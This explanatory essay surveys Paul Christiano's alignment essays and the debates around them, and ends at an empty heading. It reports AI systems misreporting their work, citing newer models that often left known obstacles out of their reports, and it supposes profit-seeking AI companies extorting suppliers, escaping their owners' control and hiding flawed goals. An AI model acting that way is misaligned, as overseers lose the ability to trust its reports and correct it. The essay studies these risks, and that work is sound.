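# Paul Christiano's Problem Statement for AI Alignment: The Steering Problem, Prosaic AI Alignment and An Unaligned Benchmark

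## The essays, their dates and the ideas they assume

AI alignment here means the problem of building powerful AI systems that try to do what their operators want. The researcher Paul Christiano set out one approach to it in *Iterated Amplification*, a sequence of essays on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish and discuss alignment work. The sequence is named after a method for training AI on tasks too complicated for a person to judge. Its page dates from 29 October 2018 and lists a preface and 22 posts in five parts, all but two of them by Christiano.

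Christiano came to alignment from learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data. While at UC Berkeley, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Amodei, Olah and others. The paper lists five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. He finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and then went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team, according to Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP.

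The first part of the sequence, "Problem statement", explains what the method is for. It has four essays:

- *The Steering Problem* asks how to turn human-level abilities into a program as useful as a well-motivated human who has them.
- *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* defines the word "aligned".
- *An unaligned benchmark* describes a powerful but unsafe AI design that a safe one would have to match.
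- *Prosaic AI alignment* makes the case for working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that developers might build without any new insight into how intelligence works.

In the preface to the sequence, Christiano calls iterated amplification a research program rather than a worked-out solution, and says it is meant to address only the alignment problem that scaled-up versions of modern machine learning would pose.

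### When Christiano wrote them

All four essays are older texts that Christiano republished, and he did not write them in the order in which the sequence presents them.

| Essay, in reading order | First version | Republished on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| *The Steering Problem* | 2014 | 13 November 2018 |
| *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* | 7 April 2018 | 15 November 2018 |
| *An unaligned benchmark* | 11 March 2018 | 17 November 2018 |
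| *Prosaic AI alignment* | 19 November 2016 | 20 November 2018 |

*Prosaic AI alignment* comes last in the sequence but is almost sixteen months older than the essay before it, *An unaligned benchmark*. The opening essay, *The Steering Problem* (2018), abridges a longer and still older document from 2014. Christiano notes that later posts in the sequence supersede most of that document. The abridged essay still includes a sample question for a future AI about whether a third party will win the US presidency in 2016.

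The essays' dates matter most for understanding the word "alignment". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, trace the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016 and cite Christiano among its first users. At that time he used it to mean understanding how to build AI that shares human values. He usually called the problem he was then concerned with "AI control", following Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He changed his usage in 2017, after Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, objected to "control" in an email discussion. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* is the newest of the four essays, although it comes second in the reading order, and the 2014 and 2016 texts predate the definition it gives.

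### The machine-learning terms

The essays take some machine learning for granted. A program that orders groceries for a household is enough to introduce the terms.

In supervised learning, a developer collects examples paired with the right answers, and training adjusts the program until its answers match them. For a program that orders groceries, the examples might be the contents of the household's fridge on a thousand Mondays, each paired with the order the household then placed. The trained program predicts what the household would have ordered, so it has little chance of shopping better than the household did.

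Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program with scores instead of right answers. The program places an order, the household scores the result, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The score is the reward, and the rule that assigns it is the reward function. A developer can write that rule by hand or train a second program to predict the scores people would give. The policy is the part of the system that picks the next order. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come, which lets the system avoid an order that would score well tonight but leave no food for Friday. Some systems also have a generative model, which predicts what the system will observe after a given action. For example, it might predict what the fridge camera will show on Thursday if a dozen eggs arrive on Monday. The system can then compare the predicted results of different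 orders before it places one.

Right answers and rewards are both training signals, the term used in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which Christiano wrote with his colleague Dario Amodei. In textbook machine learning, the signal is usually given. In practice somebody has to produce it, and a wrong signal can teach unintended and sometimes dangerous behavior. For example, if the grocery program is rewarded for saving money, it will learn to order nothing.

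Distributional shift is a difference between the situations in which a system learned and those in which it is used. Suppose the grocery program learned from a couple who then have a baby or take in a relative with a nut allergy. Its earlier scores, even if excellent, are weak evidence about what it will order next.

### What "aligned" means

Christiano calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." His model is a human assistant who is doing their best. If the assistant goes to the store for apples because they think H likes them, when H really prefers oranges, Christiano would still call the assistant aligned, though mistaken about what H wants.

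The example depends on a philosophical distinction between two readings of "trying to do what H wants". On the *de re* reading, the phrase refers to the specific thing H wants, which is oranges, and the assistant is not trying to get oranges. On the *de dicto* reading, which Christiano intends, the assistant aims to get whatever H wants, even if it is mistaken about what that is, so buying apples is an honest attempt.

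An aligned AI can therefore misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Teaching it more about H makes it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. It would also try to do what H wants when deciding whether to ask questions. For example, whether it should ask if H prefers apples or oranges depends on how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is of the answer, and how annoying H would find the question.

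Christiano admits that the definition is "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what counts as a motive in an AI system, and the reward function does not settle this. He points out that evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to say that a human is incentivized to maximize that fitness. He finds "what H wants" even more troublesome than "trying", and considers clarifying it part of the alignment problem.

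Researchers have still not solved the difficulty about motives, and many work around it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that scientists still largely lack an understanding of what coherent goals, if any, today's frontier systems have. Much safety research therefore defines alignment by behavior, as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." The apple buyer, who gets the wrong fruit by mistake, fails that test. The apple buyer also fails under Task Reliability, one of three competing meanings of alignment identified by Jha and colleagues, which counts a system as misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible. People who use the word this way can describe reducing a language model's factual errors as alignment work. Christiano would count an honest error as a problem of competence. His narrower usage,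 which he later called "intent alignment", usefully separates two kinds of failure that need different remedies. More knowledge helps the apple buyer but could make an assistant with bad motives more dangerous.

### Wei Dai's objection

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, defended the definition along these lines in a comment on the republished essay. He divided the problem of getting AI to do what people want into motivation (whether the AI tries) and competence (whether it succeeds). He argued that a well-motivated AI would still make mistakes but would be much less likely to cause human extinction, so the urgent part of the problem lies in motivation.

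Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes regularly on the forum, found the division useful but disagreed about which problems are most urgent. Problems that Dai considers crucial fall under competence, including helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. Dai wrote that even using "alignment" in Christiano's sense felt like agreeing to Christiano's priorities.

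Dai also described how an aligned AI might corrupt human values by accident. Human judgment, like a machine-learning system, may stop giving sensible answers under distributional shift. An AI could give people power faster than their moral development can keep up, or offer them pleasures they cannot resist. While trying to help, it could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

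Christiano conceded part of this. The essay says he likes broader definitions less because they include many subproblems that are much less urgent. He replied that he should have left that out, because it is bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research. He added that alignment was not obviously more important than the problems Dai had raised. He still kept the narrow meaning because he wanted to be able to discuss and try to solve different problems separately, and to compare their value.

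Dai also cited as precedent the reference site Arbital, which uses "alignment" to cover the whole question of how to develop advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes. Christiano asked whether that included making an AI better at predicting the world, since better predictions also lead to better outcomes. If it did, he said, the word would no longer distinguish alignment from capability.

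Christiano put alignment first because of a rough estimate. He gave a better than one-in-three chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 years of subjective time, and guessed that in those cases misalignment would destroy perhaps 20% of the value of the future. A third of 20% is a little under 7%, or about 0.3% a year over the 20 years. Influencing how society's values change seemed to him maybe ten times less cost-effective, but he had no similar calculation for it and said one would be useful.

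Shah relied on a different argument: a well-motivated AI would realize that it should help people work out their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Dai answered that an action is high-impact only relative to some set of values. Caution works if the AI is choosing among a few similar sets of values, but if it has little idea what matters, almost any action could be an irreversible mistake. For example, a person who cares only about reducing suffering might think that all resources should go toward preventing space colonization, and would see any other use of them as a permanent loss. This seems the most serious point in the exchange, because the case for treating motivation as the urgent part assumes that a well-meaning AI can avoid irreversible mistakes while it learns.

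Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls much the same danger "performative target shift", meaning that an AI's actions may change the preferences and values by which people later judge it. Großmann also argues that harm alone cannot prove misalignment, since an aligned system may do harm by accident, and concludes that alignment would not be enough to make AI safe. Christiano's definition is compatible with that conclusion.

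### Amplification and the need to compete

Christiano wrote the later essays with a particular solution in mind. It starts with a person facing a task too large to handle alone, such as defending a network of servers and routers, which is OpenAI's example. The person splits the task into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways those attacks might interact, gives the pieces to AI assistants, and combines their answers. In this step, called amplification, the person and the assistants together produce better judgments than the person could alone. In the next step, distillation, developers train a new model to give the combined answer directly, quickly and without the person's help. Copies of the new model then serve as the assistants for harder tasks, and the cycle repeats. Christiano hoped that a model which learns only from an aligned overseer would stay aligned as it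 became more capable. The evidence in October 2018 was slight. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reported results on only five toy algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points on a graph, and an algorithm stood in for the human. The method did about as well as supervised learning that had access to the right answers.

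A method like this could cost more than ordinary training, and Christiano wants the extra cost to be small. He calls an aligned AI competitive when it is nearly as capable and cheap as the best unaligned AI that the same techniques can produce. The idea predates the benchmark essay. In his January 2017 slides, *Scalable AI control*, he starts from a "benchmark AI" and asks for an "aligned analog" that is nearly as efficient. He also wants this to hold as the underlying techniques improve, which rules out a safety measure that is cheap for today's systems but too expensive for larger ones.

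His reason is economic. If aligned AI cost 2% more to run than unaligned AI, most companies could absorb the difference, and a law requiring them to do so would be fairly easy to enforce. If it cost ten times as much, any company that skipped alignment could undercut the rest. Christiano writes that this would create an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, and unaligned AI would gain influence as a result. Society would then face a legal and political problem, which would be easier to solve the more researchers had narrowed the cost gap, so partial success is still worth having. Competitiveness would matter less if governments could enforce an expensive standard everywhere, but Christiano preferred a technical solution that would not depend on them.

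Both requirements already appear in *The Steering Problem*, where Christiano asks for systems that work toward their owner's interests and are nearly as effective as the best goal-directed systems that could be built with the same abilities.

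## The steering problem: from human-level abilities to useful work

Most AI research tries to reproduce human abilities such as learning, planning and prediction. In *The Steering Problem*, Christiano asks what people would do with those abilities once they had them. Specifically, he asks whether a programmer who can call on human-level abilities, but cannot look inside them, could write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities.

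That is a high standard, because a capable person who wants to help can work without supervision, produce results that nobody needs to check, and pursue goals that nobody has defined precisely. Researchers can define good prediction and good planning precisely, and with unlimited computing power they could already build machines that do both. But they have no precise definition of "be as useful as possible", and more computing power would not help.

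Christiano worries about what happens if machines serve some goals much better than others. Growth is easy to define, so a programmer could probably use human-level abilities to build an autonomous company that maximizes it. If the machines were cheaper than people, such companies could displace conventional competitors. The world might fill with machines that build bigger factories and better widgets but pursue nothing that people value for its own sake. The companies could also make themselves hard to remove by, for example, paying people to protect them or campaigning to change policy.

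In 2014, Christiano thought researchers probably would not reproduce human abilities within the next few decades. He still wanted work to start early, because the problem might be hard and a late rush of new researchers might not make up the lost time. He also thought AI progress might surprise everyone, since even 15 years was 20% of the history of modern computing.

### Hugh and the black boxes

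To make the question precise, Christiano imagines a particular human, Hugh, and a set of "Hugh-level" black boxes. A black box here is a component that a programmer can use only through its inputs and outputs, and that comes with a guarantee about how well it performs. He gives three main examples:

- A question-answerer receives a statement and returns a probability that it is true. It is Hugh-level if its judgments are never predictably worse than Hugh's.
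- An online learner sees a series of labeled examples and guesses the label of the next one. It is Hugh-level if, after any series, its guess is on average at least as good as Hugh's.
- An embodied reinforcement learner acts in an environment and collects rewards, with later rewards counting for less. It is Hugh-level if, whatever it has observed so far, it can expect to do as well from then on as Hugh would.

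Hugh has a reasonably powerful computer for these comparisons, so if the input is raw camera data, he can view it as a picture before he answers.

Christiano knows that real AI research produces messier abilities without such guarantees. He uses the boxes so that work can begin before the real systems exist. He also prefers "AI complete" abilities, meaning that a human-level version of one could be used to build human-level performance on a very wide range of tasks.

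Christiano offers two ways to handle the word "well-motivated". The first is to require that the program be as useful as Hugh, whoever Hugh is. Such a program would be as useful as even the most helpful human, so nobody has to define helpfulness. The second is to rely on the word's ordinary meaning, that Hugh is motivated to help the user's project succeed.

An extreme fourth box can run any algorithm in a single step. It is in some sense Hugh-level at every precisely stated task, yet Christiano does not see how to solve the steering problem even with this box. For example, the box could instantly compare every possible timetable for a conference, but someone would first have to write a rule for deciding which of two timetables is better, and more computation does not supply that rule.

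### What "as useful as Hugh" means

Christiano defines usefulness separately for each task. Let X be something a user wants done, and let H be a black box that simulates Hugh or consults him remotely. A program P is as useful as Hugh for X if anyone can efficiently turn any project that uses H to accomplish X into one that uses P instead. The new project must not take much longer, use much more computation, other resources or human labor, or have significant additional side effects.

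Suppose a housing charity wants to find the urgent cases among 6,000 letters. Its project uses ten copies of H, each of which reads a letter in five minutes. The reading takes 500 hours of H's time, or 50 hours with all ten copies at work, and the staff spend four hours writing instructions and checking a sample. Here are three ways the project might turn out with a program in place of H:

| Replacement for H | Running time, ten copies | Staff time | Side effects | As useful for this project? |
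|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 52 hours | 4.5 hours | None | Yes |
| Program B, whose every answer needs a two-minute check | 50 hours | 204 hours | None | No |
| Program C, which telephones all 6,000 tenants to confirm its guesses | 45 hours | 4 hours | 6,000 unwanted calls | No |

All three programs find the urgent letters, but only Program A does so without significant extra resources or side effects compared with using Hugh. So far, Program A has met the definition for only one project. The definition also requires an efficient way to convert other projects, such as one in which the charity could have two copies of H read each letter and a third settle disagreements.

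One reader asked why the definition covers every project rather than requiring only that P can also accomplish X. Christiano answered that computer scientists typically define "more useful than" this way. The existence of a way to use P may not help a person who cannot find it. Under the definition, anyone who can find a way to do X with H can also find a way to do it with P. He added that the statement would mean nothing without the efficiency requirement, because the charity could then "convert" its project by ignoring P and hiring people to read the letters.

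Christiano defines usefulness in general more loosely than usefulness for a single task. Informally, he calls a program as useful as Hugh if it is as useful for the tasks people care most about. He does not say how much weight lesser tasks should get. A reader named Chantiel asked about an AI that slightly improves the music someone loves but destroys their ability to get comedy, which they care about a little. The ban on significant side effects would rule out that AI if the music project caused the damage, but it would not rule out a program that was simply bad at comedy.

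### Why a conference is hard to delegate

Christiano's main example is a capable AI that has to run an academic conference. The AI's operators could try to specify exactly what makes a conference good, but Christiano thinks this would be very slow or impossible because people's requirements are complex and varied. For example, a specification might cover cost, attendance and talk quality but omit the time people need between sessions to talk to each other. An AI that maximizes the specified score would then have no reason to schedule breaks.

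The AI could instead imitate successful organizers, but then it could never outperform them, and it would probably do worse unless someone told it which features of their work mattered and why. If an organizer once chose a distant hotel because the nearer one was closed for repairs, an imitator might learn to prefer distant hotels. In the 2014 document, Christiano adds that predicting another person accurately is itself a superhuman skill. Even if Bob is very clever, Alice can get a worse result by doing what she thinks he would do than by using her own judgment.

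The operators might also tell the AI to maximize their satisfaction with the conference. The AI would then optimize for whatever they used to measure satisfaction. A thorough evaluation would add a lot to the cost, and a superficial one would produce a conference designed to score well on that evaluation. For example, if the only measure were a form handed out at the closing dinner, the AI might spend most of the budget on the dinner.

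A human organizer who cares how the conference goes avoids much of this trouble, because they notice requirements that nobody wrote down and do not treat the feedback form as the goal.

### Why people cannot check everything

Another option is for humans to keep making the decisions and use AI systems as assistants. Christiano considers this appropriate while the systems are fairly limited, but argues in the 2014 document that it stops working at scale. He imagines a million people overseeing a billion or a trillion human-level machines. In an eight-hour day, each person would have about 29 seconds per machine if there were a billion machines, and about 0.03 seconds if there were a trillion.

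Speed is a problem too, since no engineer could approve each Google search as it arrives. People may also fail to understand the work they are checking, like a physics undergraduate in charge of a team of world-class physicists. These difficulties all get worse when machines decide how to think, for example what to investigate or how to divide their computing power. Having a person approve each of those choices would slow the whole system down. Christiano expects more autonomous operations to outcompete closely supervised ones unless people coordinate to prevent it and accept short-term sacrifices.

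Current AI agents still do work that needs checking. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes the omitted obstacles as "known". When a report leaves out such obstacles, the user can't tell blocked work from finished work without checking it. In those tests, the models therefore fell short of Hugh, whose results nobody needs to double-check.

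The finding is much weaker evidence about what the models were trying to do. The section heading in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), "Blocker Deception", suggests an intention to mislead. But a model might also leave out an obstacle because training rewarded reports that sounded successful, or because it misjudged what the user needed to know, an honest mistake that is compatible with alignment in Christiano's sense. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The models can therefore often report obstacles when told to, but this does not explain why they left them out before.

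### Candidate solutions

"The Steering Problem" (2014) surveys several approaches. The most obvious is to build an agent whose goal is to be useful, or which shares its creators' goals. Christiano thinks having the agent learn the goals is more promising than writing them down. One technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers what people want from how they behave. It would have to work for a learner far more capable than the people it observes, and allow for their mistakes. An agent whose goal is almost right is also dangerous, because it has a reason to hide the error. Christiano therefore points to research on "corrigible" agents, which cooperate when their programmers try to correct them.

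People often do good work for money without caring about the work itself, and an AI could likewise work for reward. This arrangement has the same weakness as the conference feedback form, since the agent maximizes whatever its employer evaluates. Employers could audit work at random or have some agents audit others, but the agents might collude. Christiano knew of no compelling proposal that combined these tools.

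Shared concepts would let a programmer write instructions with terms such as "helpful" or "fair" and rely on the machine to understand them as people do. An agent that works for reward may already understand language well, but it uses that understanding to predict what will earn the reward. The programmer needs to be able to build a goal directly from the concepts. Christiano could not formally define what it would mean for a program to acquire the same concepts as humans, and did not see how to solve the steering problem this way even with unlimited computation.

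Developers could also avoid explicit goals. They might build tools that only answer questions or propose plans, though most such tools need extensive human oversight. Or they might build an agent that does what it predicts a helpful human would do, but this limits the agent to actions a human would think of. Christiano suggests that the agent instead choose the action a human overseer would most approve of, which could be one the overseer would never have thought of.

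The last approach, bootstrapping, starts with a weak solution that gets some useful work out of machines only slightly smarter or faster than people. People then use those machines to help solve the problem for stronger ones, and repeat the process. Christiano writes that weak solutions "might be amplified into strong solutions", an early form of the idea behind iterated amplification.

In a later post, Christiano's *The state of the steering problem*, he assessed how far he had got with different black boxes:

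| Available ability | Christiano's assessment | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Answering any precisely posed question as well as a human | A reasonable candidate solution | Hard to test, hard to adapt to realistic abilities, and dependent on people behaving sensibly in very exotic situations |
| Very powerful prediction | Promising but unsatisfying | Needs a very powerful predictor |
| Reinforcement learning or supervised learning | Superficially plausible | He had little idea whether it would work |

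Christiano was least sure about the abilities closest to actual machine learning. These were also the most valuable case to solve, because a solution for them would imply a solution under almost any other reasonable assumptions. Overall, he found the problem much easier than he had expected.

All these solutions take human judgment as given. They count a judgment as a mistake if the person would change it after enough thought and explanation. An AI built this way might be able to detect that people were making a mistake and still not correct for it. Christiano would have liked a method that examines why a person made a judgment and works out what they really wanted. He did not know how to build one, even with a perfect model of the person and unlimited time.

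### How readers received the essay

Rohin Shah liked that the 2018 essay treats progress in AI capabilities as something to put to good use, rather than setting it against safety. But Shah asked how the framing helps to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It seemed to need a further argument, either that AI is unlikely to pose a great threat before it reaches human level, which Shah mostly believed, or that the solutions would also work for weaker systems. The definition does cover a weaker Hugh with equally weak boxes. It fits less well when a system is far better than people at some things and far worse at others, because no single human is then a natural comparison.

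Ben Pace, another reader on the forum, nominated the essay for the 2018 Review, a retrospective on that year's posts, and wrote that it had given him his first real understanding of what motivated Christiano's research. Rafael Harth, who had read much of the sequence twice, could not see why the sequence included the steering problem. The essay assumes that human-level abilities already exist and covers how to use them, while iterated amplification trains a system from the ground up.

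Pace replied that the essay connects a problem civilization will probably face to a clear technical question and explains why the question is urgent. He agreed that much of the later work relaxes the assumption of human-level performance. Harth's structural objection is sound, but as an introduction the essay still explains why capable machines might not be useful.

### Goals that come with the abilities

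The steering problem also leaves out a danger that Christiano identified in the post announcing the 2014 document. He wrote that the problem covers a large part of what most people mean by AI safety, but certainly not all of it. Developers might introduce unwanted goals while building the human-level abilities, either by accident or because that is the easiest way to get the abilities. A black box with such a goal could meet its guarantee in every test and still act against its users later.

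Pace's *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) described a related danger. A useful system may fail once something more capable than its designers looks for weaknesses in it, and in AI that adversary may be the system itself. Pace compared this to a prison where the staff give inmates work. If guards watch one office block, they can reward good work there, but prisoners who want to dig a tunnel will dig it in the next block. The guards get more useful work but are no safer. Pace understood Christiano to expect that AI researchers would by default solve such security problems while making systems useful. One commenter replied that developers should try to avoid creating a powerful adversary at all, which would require very low failure rates but not a defense against an active attacker.

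Christiano had grown more optimistic about steering, which made him suspect that it was a smaller part of the safety problem than he had thought. He feared that the rest depended on the techniques developers used to build AI, so nobody could state it precisely without further assumptions. He had begun to consider deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, though at the time he thought it "very improbable" that its various architectures could yield human-level AI.

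## Prosaic AI alignment: the case for starting from existing methods

In November 2016, Christiano defined "prosaic AGI" as AGI that can replicate human behavior and is built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He argued that it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

Christiano's example starts with a large neural network that reproduces fast, intuitive human thinking. Developers connect it to simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, then train the whole system with a form of RL. Researchers in 2016 were already exploring the likely ingredients, including imitation learning (copying demonstrations), model-based RL (planning with a learned model of the world) and hierarchical RL (breaking a long task into smaller ones).

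The argument has four steps:

1. Developers might build AGI this way, and nobody has a convincing argument that they can't.
2. They would probably train it by RL. Christiano thought other methods would need new ideas to get beyond human performance.
3. Nobody has a ready way to make an RL system pursue what people want.
4. Building the system would not necessarily reveal one. Developers would learn which architecture works and how to train it, but by definition they would gain no deep insight into intelligence.

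Christiano concluded that researchers could start working on alignment immediately. Having the AI available to study might make them several times more efficient, but he did not expect it to take the field from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem.

Christiano found two approaches to alignment intuitively appealing. An AI could infer people's preferences from their behavior and try to satisfy them, or it could understand natural language and carry out instructions. In 2016 nobody could write code for either, or even say which experiments to run first. But a programmer could already write code that might produce superhuman RL, given enough computing power and adjustment.

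Christiano also argued that if alignment is very easy, researchers should be able to solve it now, or at least find a candidate solution, and move on. This point is weaker than the rest of his argument, because alignment may be easy only for researchers who can test a real system.

### The company that maximizes profit

To show what could go wrong, Christiano imagines a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a company run by software, that developers train by RL to maximize profit. A DAO that delivers parcels might at first plan better routes and charge less than its rivals. The shareholders collect the profits as long as they control its computers and reward signal, and the law can restrain it. Christiano thought such companies would probably benefit humanity even if they reinvested everything they earned.

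With more powerful RL, the same training would also favor lobbying against a road-safety rule or extorting a supplier if that raised profits. Such companies could eventually become more powerful than their owners and the police. Nobody would then have a way to make them represent the shareholders' interests, because RL can optimize an easily calculated number such as profit, but there is no comparable score for what the shareholders want.

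People could respond by agreeing to use only restricted AI that they can still control. But anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage. Suppose ten companies of equal size sign it. Nine keep to it and grow 10% a year, while the tenth secretly removes the restrictions and grows 30% a year. During the fourteenth year, the tenth company becomes larger than the other nine combined.

Christiano compared this situation to the one nuclear weapons created. He thought humanity could probably handle it, but with "a significant risk of trouble", especially if AI progress were rapid, politics were tense or many separate groups were developing AI. He was unwilling to accept that risk, because he thought there were few other ways for humanity to ruin its future permanently.

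### The 2016 estimates

Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He cited the previous 30 years, in which learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that require an understanding of how to think. In 2014 he had still thought deep learning very unlikely to lead to AGI. The two statements do not strictly conflict, since prosaic AGI could use other existing methods, but his priorities had clearly changed.

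If prosaic AGI was possible, Christiano saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AGI within 10 to 20 years (late 2026 to late 2036). He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times more important if AI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later, because extra work tends to matter less once people have done a lot.

That factor of ten makes early arrival important even if it is unlikely. Suppose the chance of AI within 15 years is 10%, and an hour of work is worth 10 units if AI comes early and 1 if it comes late. The early case contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the hour's expected value, and the late case contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. More than half the expected value of working on alignment therefore comes from the early case, in which Christiano thought AI was much more likely to be prosaic.

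Christiano expected prosaic alignment work to be useful even if AGI needed new ideas, since AGI would probably still use many existing techniques. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, he said that aligning expert systems (programs based on explicit rules) would probably involve much of the same reasoning as aligning systems that learn, though he doubted that the final algorithm would look the same.

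### What knowing the details would save

Christiano argued against waiting until the details of the first AGI are known, because existing alignment proposals hardly depend on most of those details. Even if each possible design needed a completely different approach to alignment, he wrote, knowing the design in advance would speed up the work by at most a factor of 1/(probability of the most likely design).

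Suppose there are three possible designs, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A researcher who has one hour and doesn't know which design will be used should spend it on the most likely one. That hour has a 0.5 chance of being useful, so knowing the design in advance would double its expected value (1/0.5 = 2).

One reader thought the formula should use the least likely possibility instead. The reader imagined a field that divides its effort in proportion to the probabilities, then learns the answer and puts everything into the right approach:

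| Design | Probability | Hours out of 100 before the answer is known | Speedup if this design wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 50 | 2 |
| B | 0.3 | 30 | 3.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 20 | 5 |

The probability-weighted average speedup is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3.3 + 0.2 × 5, or about 3, which is higher than Christiano's bound.

Christiano explained that he meant the expected impact of the first marginal unit of effort, which goes to the most likely possibility. A researcher who bets on the wrong design might accomplish far less than one who knew the answer. The reader accepted this, but pointed out that a group would still spread its work to reduce the risk. Both calculations are right, but they answer different questions. On average, the split puts 38 of the 100 hours into the winning design, compared with 50 if everyone works on design A. Splitting makes sense once extra hours on design A start to achieve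 less.

The bound is reassuring only when there are few possible designs. With 20 equally likely designs, the bound would be 20, and waiting would look more attractive. Christiano thought that the details most likely to matter were large-scale architectural choices, for which there were relatively few options.

### MIRI's objection

Researchers at MIRI had a more basic doubt, that aligning prosaic AGI is probably infeasible. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI, described the dispute as one between "messy" and "principled" AGI. Developers find a messy AGI by searching through a huge number of possible programs, for example with gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. They design a principled one from a theory that specifies how to reason, much as probability theory specifies how to update beliefs. Taylor attributed the MIRI view mainly to Eliezer Yudkowsky,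 Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares, and noted that others there disagreed.

In Taylor's account, a principled design lets people understand why the AI acts as it does. For example, minimax, a classic game-playing method, chooses the move with the best outcome against an opponent's strongest replies, so a person can see why the program made its move. Developers lack this understanding if they instead search for any program that does well on small tasks and hope it will also do well on large ones. The program they find may have learned to reason well while pursuing a goal they didn't intend.

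Taylor thought Christiano was guided by a different intuition, that almost every technical problem is either tractable or impossible for a good reason. Researchers should therefore try to align the AI techniques that already work until they either succeed or find the reason they can't. Safety researchers are also a small part of the field, so they are unlikely to invent a separate kind of AI that can compete with everyone else's.

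Many MIRI researchers compared AI training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who want other things. Christiano preferred to compare it to animal breeding. He told AI Impacts that breeding a docile, friendly animal modestly smarter than humans seemed like it might work. By his account, MIRI replied that the animal would not stay friendly after a radical change in its intelligence or situation. Christiano did not see why it had to, if it could help people breed a slightly smarter friendly animal next. The disagreement is partly about whether small errors build up over many such steps or each generation can correct them.

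Christiano's essay argues that nobody should be confident that prosaic AI alignment is infeasible, because showing that a problem can't be solved means ruling out every possible solution, much like trying to show that nobody can break into a computer system. In the interview, he added that if you generate algorithmic problems at random, many are impossible, but most of the others can be solved with a year, ten years or a hundred years of work. He gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve alignment on paper in advance, and thought MIRI would put the chance above zero but low.

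This reply answers a claim of strict impossibility, but much of MIRI's pessimism is about practice. As Christiano described it, MIRI expects that even if a solution exists, a safe system will need extra steps that large, chaotic organizations will get wrong. Taylor also pointed out that Christiano's goal is very general, and that turning any powerful AI technique into an equally capable aligned system may be far harder than finding one good AI. Christiano conceded that messier problems are more likely to need a lot of work, so experience with clean algorithmic problems may be a poor guide to alignment.

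He also replies that demonstrating infeasibility would be extremely valuable. People would know that they could not quickly catch up on alignment after building prosaic AGI, and could start preparing to coordinate. AI researchers might also take alternative approaches more seriously. Christiano acted on this idea in *Prize for probable problems*, which offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his preferred approach was doomed.

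The effect of such a result would depend on what it ruled out and whom it convinced. Christiano told AI Impacts that a proof that no method can perfectly align arbitrarily sophisticated AI would not be "that damning", since a method might still work almost all the time. Strong evidence that anything resembling existing techniques would kill everyone would be much worse, but it could also persuade people not to build the AI. He said he might become almost as pessimistic as MIRI if the problem were insoluble and nobody could give a better explanation of why than MIRI already had.

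That last case is the difficult one for his reply. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky objected that he could not see any consistent way to fill in the details so that the scheme would work. He thought each of Christiano's answers seemed to solve one difficulty and worsen another. Such an objection may be correct without being a proof, and Christiano said that very few people in machine learning agreed with MIRI's intuitions or even understood where they came from. Wei Dai, who expected aligned AI to cost more for many messy reasons, also doubted that research would find a fundamental obstruction. So prosaic alignment could be infeasible in practice without anyone producing the demonstration Christiano hoped for.

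### What reward does to a learner

Years later, alignment researcher Alex Turner challenged the essay's claim that nobody can use RL to implement human wishes. "Reward is not the optimization target," Turner wrote in a comment. During training, a reward strengthens whatever processes inside the system led to the rewarded action, but the system does not have to want the reward. For example, a delivery company trained on profit might acquire a drive to enlarge its fleet, because a larger fleet usually came before higher profit in training. Turner suggested that wisely chosen rewards might therefore produce a mind that carries out human wishes, even if the rewards don't describe those wishes.

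Christiano agreed that RL produces a system that gets a lot of reward in situations like those it trained on, and that this system need not be trying to get reward. But he did not think anyone knew how to choose rewards that would lead to the right kind of mind. He saw a "huge gap" between saying that rewards have unpredictable effects and having a way to implement human wishes. Turner had at first read the essay as claiming that no practical method could be found, but agreed with the weaker claim that nobody yet knows one.

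The exchange complicates the profit example but doesn't refute the essay's premise. Turner asked why the shareholders needed to keep control of the reward signal. If the company pursues a larger fleet rather than reward, the shareholders may not be able to restrain it by threatening to withhold reward, though they might still be able to change it if they control its further training.

### How "prosaic" changed its meaning

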